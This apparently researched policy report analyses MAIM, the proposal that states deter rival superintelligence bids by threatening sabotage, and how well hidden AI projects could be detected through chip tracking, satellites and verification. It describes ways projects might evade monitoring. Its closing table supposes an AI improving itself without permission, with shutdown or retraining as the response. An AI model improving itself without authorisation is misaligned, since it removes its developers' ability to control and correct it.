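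The inspection games give some reason to expect the opposite. If players respond mainly to their own risk of getting caught, better detection should make them arm less, even below the model's threshold. If the deterrer didn't notice this change and kept attacking on suspicion as often as before, it would attack more targets that had not armed.

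## Threats between states to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it give the rival control over everyone else. They proposed turning this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes the "mutual assured destruction" that discouraged nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

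### Why a state might attack

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia. On this argument, rivals also have reason to fear that the developer will lose control of its AI, which would put other countries in danger too.

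Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research without human help and design their successors. The United States and China may be only months apart, but a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state racing for superintelligence would risk war unless its rivals did not see the technology's importance, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. A rival might gamble on a limited attack because the developer would also want to avoid nuclear war.

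MAIM's supporters think that sabotage would be easy at present. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. Protecting all this would take time and slow the developer down. The damage to Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that data centres are physically vulnerable, but it isn't evidence of whether a state would attack a rival to slow its AI research, or whether such an attack would work.

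To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on a ladder of responses, from mild, covert disruption to open attack. States would also discuss which developments would trigger sabotage, and let each other check what their data centres were doing. They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival became alarmed.

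Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of acting first, unlike mutual assured destruction, which relies on the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, because inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the June 2025 attacks, and a second war began eight months later.

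### MAIM in the terms of the model

The five quantities in Debs and Monteiro's model all have counterparts here.

| Quantity | Counterpart in AI | What MAIM's supporters expect |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from arming (*G*) | Power over rivals from getting superintelligence first | Enormous |
| Cost of an attack (*c*) | Damage from the sabotage and from any conflict that follows | Manageable, if both sides know the ladder |
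| Cost of arming (*k*) | Spending on the bid, including protection against sabotage | Billions of dollars |
| Detection probability (*p*) | The chance of clear evidence before the bid pays off | Good enough to act on, and better with inspections |
| Effectiveness of an attack (*N*) | How long sabotage keeps the rival from trying again | Possibly months or years |

The United States and China both develop AI openly, so "arming" here means a bid for dominance, such as a recursion, rather than AI development in general. A mistaken attack is one against a rival that was developing AI but not making such a bid.

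Deterrence through monitoring is very difficult if the stakes are as high as MAIM estimates. By the model's formula, if dominance is worth a hundred times what a bid for it costs, the deterring state has to catch 99 of every 100 bids.

### When attacks are cheap

Sabotage could cost the attacker far less than an invasion. In the earlier two-period example, an attack destroyed 0.1 of the pie. The table shows the effect of changing that cost, with the gain from arming held at 0.4, the cost of arming at 0.05 and the detection probability at 0.5.

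| Cost of an attack | Suspicion that justifies an attack | Target arms | Chance of attack | Share of attacks that are mistaken | Expected loss from attacks and arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 10% | 76% | 89% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 40% | 80% | 56% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 86% | 86% | 13% | 0.30 |

When attacking does the deterrer little harm, it is willing to attack on very little suspicion, so the target makes a bid in only about 10 of every 100 confrontations. The deterrer still attacks in about 76 of the 100, and about 68 of those attacks hit a target that was not making a bid. The frequency of attacks barely falls because it must be high enough to deter arming, and what the target stands to gain or lose has not changed. Doubling the target's gain, which would be closer to the stakes assumed in MAIM, would raise the share of mistaken attacks to 95 per cent.

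MAIM's supporters could fairly reply that a mistake matters less when the attack is mild, since the expected loss falls from 0.10 to 0.02, but this holds only if the sabotage does not escalate. If it had a 16 per cent chance of setting off a war that destroyed half the pie, the expected loss would return to 0.10. A government that overlooked this risk would attack at 5 per cent suspicion, although the true expected loss would justify an attack only at 25 per cent.

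Anonymity also makes sabotage less risky for the attacker. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticise MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence, and that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the fear of sabotage can deter a bid even if nobody can trace the sabotage. That seems right, but a state that expects to escape blame has less reason to check its evidence before it attacks.

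### If sabotage only slows a project down

These figures assume that an attack always stops the programme. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI, doubts this. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model and the chips are spread across many sites with different owners. Its author had seen tabletop exercises in which people playing the United States and China covertly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but no amount of sabotage or even open attack stopped them. The essay acknowledges that these exercises are a small sample of role-playing.

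The model gives a similar result when attacks cost little and are unreliable. The target then always arms, and the deterrer keeps attacking as long as the average benefit covers the cost. At a cost of 0.02, sabotage that works one time in ten is still worth trying, because it saves 0.04 on average. Sabotage would be constant but never mistaken, because the target would always be arming. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, similarly argues that defences that make an attack likely to fail do little to deter it if trying costs almost nothing.

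Sabotage might instead work reliably but wear off quickly. In the longer version of the game, suppose an attack prevents arming for one period and each side values the next period at 70 per cent of the current one. Cutting the cost of an attack from 0.1 to 0.02 then lowers arming from 37 to 6 per cent and raises the share of attacks that are mistaken from 60 to 93 per cent. The danger to innocent targets shrinks only if sabotage often fails outright. A short delay doesn't remove it, because a deterrer can repeat a low-cost attack.

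### Whether a rival could see the bid coming

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments could easily miss a bid for dominance or see one that isn't there, and he gives four reasons.

Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with R1, which had needed much less hardware than leading American models. The best reply is that a recursion would involve a huge fleet of AIs, which would be hard to run without a lot of hardware. This makes a tiny secret bid less likely, but doesn't help an outsider tell what a large data centre is doing. A government might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid. The model behind the table leaves out such false alarms,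 so they would add to the mistaken attacks shown there.

Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent within days or even minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest a recursion would take months or years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier stage if it turned out faster. But governments would have to choose that stage before they knew how fast a recursion would be, and if they chose one that was too late, they could have no time to respond.

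Another difficulty is the number of places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models, some of them at several sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI could help with verification in the far future, when development may need fewer centralised resources. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. For now, MAIM's defenders have a better answer, which is the size of the data centres that leading projects need.

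Finally, Arnold worries that watching a rival can itself cause trouble. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research too, and the rival may spread false information to seem further behind than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies would spy on AI projects anyway, and that agreed inspections could eventually supplement the spying. Both points are reasonable, but Coe and Vaynman's problem applies to these inspections too, because an inspector who learns enough to rule out a recursion might also learn how to build a better AI.

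Hendrycks and Khoja also say that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The model supports this, since its deterrer attacks whenever that seems worthwhile, whether or not it has announced a doctrine. MAIM's proposals can, however, change the model's quantities. Inspections raise the probability of detection and could end both arming and attacks if they raised it enough, but remote, lightly protected data centres keep attacks easy, which makes a larger share of them mistaken.

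Low-cost attacks may also make an agreement harder to reach, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead towards one. In the longer game, the deterrer won't pay the target more to stay unarmed than occasional attacks would cost. If the cost of an attack fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the detection probability needed for the earlier deal between very patient states would rise from 80 to 96 per cent. The model leaves out the possibility, which Hendrycks and Khoja rely on, that a threatened state would accept inspections to end the sabotage.

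### Whether the threat would hold a rival back

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, doubt that the threat is believable. Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and each would hardly know enough about the other's progress to justify a war. If both governments adopted MAIM anyway, each would watch the other with near-paranoia, in what the three call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

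They also argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as it would by suffering an attack, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. The same is true in the model, where a target that the deterrer catches loses only its investment. A harsher attack would deter more, but it would sometimes hit an innocent target.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. By refusing inspections and ignoring early sabotage, it would also give others "ample confirmation" that it was hostile. The claim about spending is plausible, but treating such behaviour as confirmation of hostility is dangerous, because American officials read Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in much the same way before 2003. A state that has just been sabotaged has an obvious reason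 to keep foreigners out of its data centres, whatever it is doing inside them.

MIRI thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is the lack of a workable red line. AI systems take over research from people gradually, so no single step clearly counts as the start of a recursion. A model trained for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research, and even its developer can't reliably predict this. MIRI also finds the argument for transparency circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to get a government access to a rival's projects, but the government needs that access to know when to carry out the threat.

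MIRI would therefore move the line much further back, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute that leading AI requires. In the model's terms, this should greatly raise the detection probability, because factories and very large data centres are easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research. It would also mean giving up some of the civilian benefits of advanced AI, as MIRI accepts, since a company that wanted the chips for medical research would cross the line too.

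Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious once it happens, whereas a government might cross a vague line on AI without realising it, and its rival might not be sure that it had.

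Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make those projects hard to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. In the model, resilience can discourage attacks, but discouraging low-cost attacks takes a lot of protection. If an attack costs 0.1, the deterrer gives up once fewer than one in four attacks would succeed. If it costs 0.02, the deterrer gives up only once fewer than one in twenty would succeed. The deterrer then has to accept whatever the rival builds, so resilience makes most sense if AI progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects.

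Protecting AI projects against only some kinds of attack might be worse than not protecting them at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. The bottom row of the earlier table, where the cost of an attack is 0.3, shows a case like this. Few attacks are mistaken, but mistaken attacks are slightly more common than before, and each does far more damage.

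### Models of a rival's intentions

Debs and Monteiro model a deterrer that is unsure what its rival has done, whereas Patell and Guest model one that is unsure whether its rival is restrained or aggressive. In Patell and Guest's games, both states know that one of them will get a decisive advantage from AI, but only that state knows which type it is. It can send a costly signal of restraint, and the other state then chooses whether to attack before the advantage arrives.

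If there is no believable signal, the payoffs imply that the weaker state attacks when the chance that its rival is aggressive, multiplied by the harm of being at the rival's mercy, is greater than the harm of war. If being at the rival's mercy is fifty times as harmful as war, any chance above 2 per cent is enough.

Patell and Guest find that spending money up front as a signal can't distinguish restrained states from aggressive ones, because an aggressive state would also pay, wait until it had the advantage and then exploit it. A promise binds an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. A state's intentions may also change once great power is within reach, so even an honest signal today may not reassure others about what that state will do next year.

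Real governments would be less certain than the players in these games. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that it would use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival gave each of these a one-in-five chance, and treated them as independent, the combined chance would be 0.8 per cent. That is well below the 2 per cent that would justify war in the example, so modest reassurance could be enough to keep the peace.

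Other recent models of rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, bear less directly on attacks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a nuclear stand-off with a race to deploy AGI. The prospect of a more destructive nuclear war makes a first strike less attractive, but holding back in the AGI race does nothing to reduce the risk of disaster, so players deploy at the same point however bad the disaster would be. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared dangers such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. Neither result shows how a state would respond to an ambiguous signal about a rival's project.

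### Where rivalry over AI differs from secret arming

Debs and Monteiro's model fits this rivalry best if a bid for dominance is a distinct act, takes months to produce results and depends on equipment that an attack can destroy. It fits less well in several other respects, including that only one side in the model can arm.

The United States and China are both developing advanced AI, so each would be trying to deter the other while also being a target. An attack could then help the attacker win the race as well as remove a threat. Arnold describes how this might escalate, with each side expecting to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence and therefore wanting to strike first. But a state that thinks it can still win has less reason to risk a war, and a state that can copy its rival's work may not want to stop it at all. Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans get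 to AGI first, steal what it can and aim to make better use of the technology. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking find no fear that a moment of strategic defeat is approaching. If those reports are right, Beijing currently thinks the United States would gain much less from winning the race than MAIM's supporters think it would.

MAIM needs AI progress that is fast enough to be decisive but slow enough to interrupt. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage only if capabilities jumped very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a faster jump gives rivals less time to notice and respond. A recursion lasting several months might meet both conditions. One lasting a few days would leave no time for an attack, so a frightened government might attack well before it began. IAPS's *Crucial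 Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the size of the gap matters more than who crosses a particular threshold first. If China always stayed nearly level with the United States, it would probably remain a great power.

The effects of attacking an AI project are harder to predict than those of attacking a reactor, because a trained model can be copied. The model is a set of files, and a copy stored elsewhere can survive the destruction of the data centre that produced it. The developer would still need chips to run it and to train a successor, so an attack that destroyed enough hardware could cause a long delay. But if only the building was lost and spare computing power was available, the project might restart quickly. The files can also be stolen, and a state that has stolen its rival's best model has less to fear from that rival but may become a target itself.

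Civilian uses of AI are probably the biggest obstacle to telling a guilty target from an innocent one. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work in the same way, so checking one means looking into the other. Their view fits the present better, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, though a separate government project might be easier to identify. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. These standards would still not show whether a civilian laboratory had started recursive self-improvement.

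An attack on a data centre could also disrupt hospitals, banks and other businesses that rely on it. A country that expected to lose such services in a mistaken attack would, unlike the innocent target in the model, have good reason to prove its innocence beforehand and to retaliate afterwards.

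## How much AI development can be hidden

Jason Arnold and MAIM's supporters disagree about whether a government would notice a rival's bid for superintelligence. Several research groups have studied parts of this question, estimating how many AI chips smugglers have moved, how large a data centre must be for satellites to recognise it, and how much computing power it takes to invent a better algorithm. The evidence is most detailed for chips, which somebody has to make, ship and pay for.

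### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's, roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

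A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total by looking at both steps.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI added up the smuggling cases described in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling.

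The result depends mostly on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the true total is about 190,000 if investigators find 80 per cent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they find 25 per cent, and 1.5 million if they find 10 per cent. Epoch AI allows for this whole range, though a note to the same report puts the top at 60 per cent. It takes 25 per cent as its middle value, partly because of research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than tax evasion, and Epoch AI says that the evidence can't settle the rate. Its method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

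The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000 chips, with an even wider interval.

The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but they rely on some of the same cases. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each. This narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two estimates' errors are unrelated. An earlier estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, 452,000 H100-equivalents, adds only limited support, because both it and Epoch AI's second method build on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) had searched three Chinese online marketplaces and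 found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' reported stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Officials also learn of cases before the public does. The US Commerce Department had put shipments to Supermicro's customer on hold long before the indictment made the case public. A government might therefore detect more smuggling, and sooner, than Epoch AI's sources suggest.

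Smuggled chips are not necessarily part of a secret AI project. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists Chinese universities that sought AI chips for purposes such as running a container terminal remotely and building a smart classroom. But suspicion can remain even when the buyer and the stated purpose are known. The university with the container project, for example, has also supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer.

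The estimate also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent over the internet, which US rules generally allow. Counting only the chips inside China would therefore understate the compute Chinese developers can use.

### Data centres on land and under water

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can mostly detect data centres above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. A site a tenth as large can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket.

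The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the detection limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

A search for large sites must also avoid raising too many false alarms. If software checked 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, it would produce 1,000. Electricity records can also cause false alarms, because some cryptocurrency mines draw power much as an AI data centre does. The US government has identified 137 mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts around the clock.

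Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They stress that this range is very uncertain. For a rough upper limit, they use Epoch AI's records, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could leave only about a million unaccounted for. But a chip with a known owner may still be in an unknown location, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers sites holding only 15 per cent of the total.

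How much a hidden site of this size matters depends on how much compute a dangerous AI would take. The proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 typically manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would take about three days to pass the lowest limit and about eight years to reach the highest. The treaty with the lowest limit would also monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, a threshold about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites can reliably find.

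*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examined whether a state could train a leading model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Companies have already built small underwater data centres. Microsoft ran 864 servers off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates a commercial site off Hainan.

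Teague and colleagues find that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a serious obstacle. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would accept this difficulty, and such a state would probably find it easier to hide a data centre on land.

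An underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance, partly because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables. Once the site was running, underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its electrical equipment, but wind farms and ships' generators make a similar sound.

### Whether a small secret project would fall behind

A hidden project also has to achieve something before anyone finds it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, studied this problem for *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. The group calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

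According to the project's estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Plan A*, a well-run Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (80 per cent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

Recent smuggling suggests this assumption matters. Even if the United States had clear evidence of all the alleged smuggling, it would still lack such evidence for the other 360,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate, which are about 1.6 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The comparison is loose, because smugglers had two years and sold to many separate buyers. Still, to keep a Chinese project below 1.4 per cent, the United States would probably have to track chips much better than it did in 2024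 and 2025.

The AI Futures Project argues that a secret project with little compute would fall far behind because compute drives progress. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8 times. If another tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long. Progress that took a leading project four months would take the secret one 12 years, or between 4 and 21 years using the ends of the interval.

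*Introducing Plan A* (2026) concludes that the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a rival using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario, however, the legal projects pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts, which gives a secret project time to catch up. That is one reason the plan aims to finish its safety work within a decade or two.

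Slow progress also makes discovery more likely. A secret project with a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year would have an 89 per cent chance of being discovered within ten years, but only a 36 per cent chance within two. Anything that speeds up the project therefore helps it stay hidden until it succeeds.

Better algorithms could do this. They spread more easily than chips, so Plan A tries to make the legal projects advance mainly by adding compute, which a secret project can't copy. But one reader asked what would stop a secret project from inventing for itself the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to develop.

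The same reader raised the possibility of a completely different kind of AI that needed far less compute. The project's central figure for hidden compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. (The scenario assumes that the world will have many more chips by then.) By the reader's rough estimate, that much hardware performs at least as many operations per second as 1.5 million human brains. If AI could use it as efficiently as a brain does, a shortage of chips would hardly matter. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that sudden breakthroughs needing far less compute than leading projects use seem to be rare, and that nothing in the plan would obviously make them more common. This is a good reason to think such a breakthrough unlikely, but it might not be enough to reassure a frightened government.

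The forecast also depends on when the deal starts. In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the project team says that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion. A rival could then start with AIs that already do much of the research. The team also says its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and that it remains substantially uncertain.

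### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who have located a group of chips still have to find out what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways to check projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
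| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Readings such as power use show whether the declared work accounts for all the compute | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
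| Interviews | Inconsistent answers reveal violations | Depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries find the results hard to check |

A developer could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues want the technical layers to show whether a developer is obeying the rules without exposing its models or code, which would ease the problem that made inspections dangerous for Iraq. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted to run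 the checks.

If each of the six layers of detection had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch 98 per cent of violations. But inspectors can't attach sensors to chips they haven't found, so unless every chip carries monitoring equipment from the factory, the search for a hidden site would fall mostly to whistleblowers, interviews and spies. On the same assumptions, those three would catch 87.5 per cent. In practice they would often fail together, because a state that can frighten its scientists into silence can also coach them for interviews.

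Automated checks of known chips already perform well in tests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report 98.2 per cent accuracy for software that classifies a chip's work from outside signals, without seeing the model or its data. If the software were wrong equally often about innocent and forbidden work, it would raise about 180 false alarms for every 10,000 innocent jobs, so an alarm could justify a closer look but hardly an attack.

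### Training spread across many places

Inspectors can monitor large data centres more easily than small ones, and developers have good reason to use large ones. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so they work best close together with very fast connections. Decentralised training reduces the traffic between groups of chips, so the groups can be further apart.

Clark (2025) describes tests of one such method, streaming DiLoCo. Researchers used it to train models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and these models performed about as well as ones trained the ordinary way. The largest was about a hundredth the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. In simulations of training with up to 100 billion parameters, the method's efficiency gains over an earlier version grew with model size. These results date from early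 2025, so they do not show what developers can do now.

Decentralised training still needs chips, and a complete national count would include them. But treaties are likely to monitor only groups of chips above a certain size, so a project spread over many smaller sites could escape monitoring. Low-bandwidth training may also make it practical to use ordinary graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, and leave open whether developers could break a treaty with ordinary cards. If they could, a count of specialised chips would be a less reliable measure of how much training a country could do.

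### Research that needs few chips

Algorithmic improvements are the hardest part of AI development to observe. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind the algorithms of Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, which Scher calls "effectively undetectable".

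But inventing an algorithm takes less compute than showing that it works for a leading model. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and other research that Scher cites finds that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. A secret project might therefore find promising ideas without attracting attention, but need a larger and more visible set of chips to learn which ones were worth using. Scher says that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute would hold back leading research.

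Because small experiments are hard to see, many of the 28 checks that Scher lists concern people. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to leading AI development, which is few enough for governments to watch the most important ones. Rewards could encourage whistleblowers. A US programme for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could also search a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request such inspections anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

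Scher guesses that a ban would reduce leading AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The ban would become harder to enforce once AIs did most of the research, since AIs are easier to copy and harder to find than human experts. A project would then need fewer people, so fewer people could inform on it. But Scher notes that closely monitoring AIs raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

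Developers can also learn from a rival's model without repeating the research behind it. Mahmood (2026) testified to a committee of the US Congress that OpenAI has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying American models by training on their outputs. A country that did this could have better AI than its chips and known research would suggest. A company may also have a better model than any it has released, and outsiders can't learn this by counting its chips either.

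As algorithms improve, hidden chips would have to do steadily less computation to train an equally capable AI. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once academic computers can train a dangerous AI, neither side will be able to verify that the other is keeping to a deal.

### Why these figures are not the model's detection probability

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the detection probability *p* is the chance that the deterrer gets clear evidence of arming before the target becomes stronger. For AI, the deterrer would have to find the project, learn that it was a bid for dominance, and do both in time to act. Suppose it had a 90 per cent chance of finding the site, then a 50 per cent chance of recognising its purpose, and then a 60 per cent chance of doing so early enough. The detection probability would be 27 per cent. In the report's earlier examples, deterring arming required a detection probability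 of 87.5 per cent, or 99 per cent if dominance was worth a hundred times the cost of a bid for it.

| Figure | What it measures | What *p* would also require |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of smuggling detected | An assumption about how much smuggling comes to light, sometimes long afterwards | Timely discovery, and knowledge of what the chips are for |
| All sites above 10 megawatts found | How well software recognised one sample of buildings | Knowledge of who uses a site and why |
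| 0.1–1.4% of world compute diverted | How much a rival could take without leaving clear evidence | The chance of catching the project later, before it succeeds |
| 98.2% accuracy | How well software classifies work on monitored chips | The chance that the project uses monitored chips |
| Half of innovations needed less than 8 H100-equivalents | How little compute some research takes | The chance that a spy or whistleblower reveals it |

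Nuclear inspectors have a more definite goal than inspectors of AI development would. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the IAEA's standards aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The deadline for detecting the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium is one month. Nobody has agreed on how much compute would be equivalent to that amount of uranium, and the strict limits in the proposed treaties differ by a factor of a thousand.

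Learning what a site is used for may be the hardest of the three tasks. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as admitting that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who is using it. A government might find a large Chinese data centre, estimate its compute correctly and still not know whether it was running chatbots or training a successor to the country's best model.

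In the model, clear evidence of arming is never wrong, but an unexplained data centre would be ambiguous evidence. If satellites found more of these sites without showing what they were for, a nervous government would have more places to suspect, and perhaps to attack, but would be no better able to tell a rival that was arming from one that was not.

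## Concealed progress among AI companies and by AI systems

Much hidden AI development takes place inside private companies, which often finish a model months before they release it and sometimes never release it. Rivals may fear what a company is holding back. A developer may also have reason to fear its own AI, if the AI could make itself more capable without permission. The terms of the secret-arming model apply to these cases roughly as follows.

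| Who fears whom | Target | Arming | Preventive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company fears another company | The company with the hidden lead | Training stronger models and using them for research | Hacking or sabotage, which are crimes |
| A developer fears its own AI | The AI | Improving itself or its successor without permission | Shutting the AI down or retraining it |
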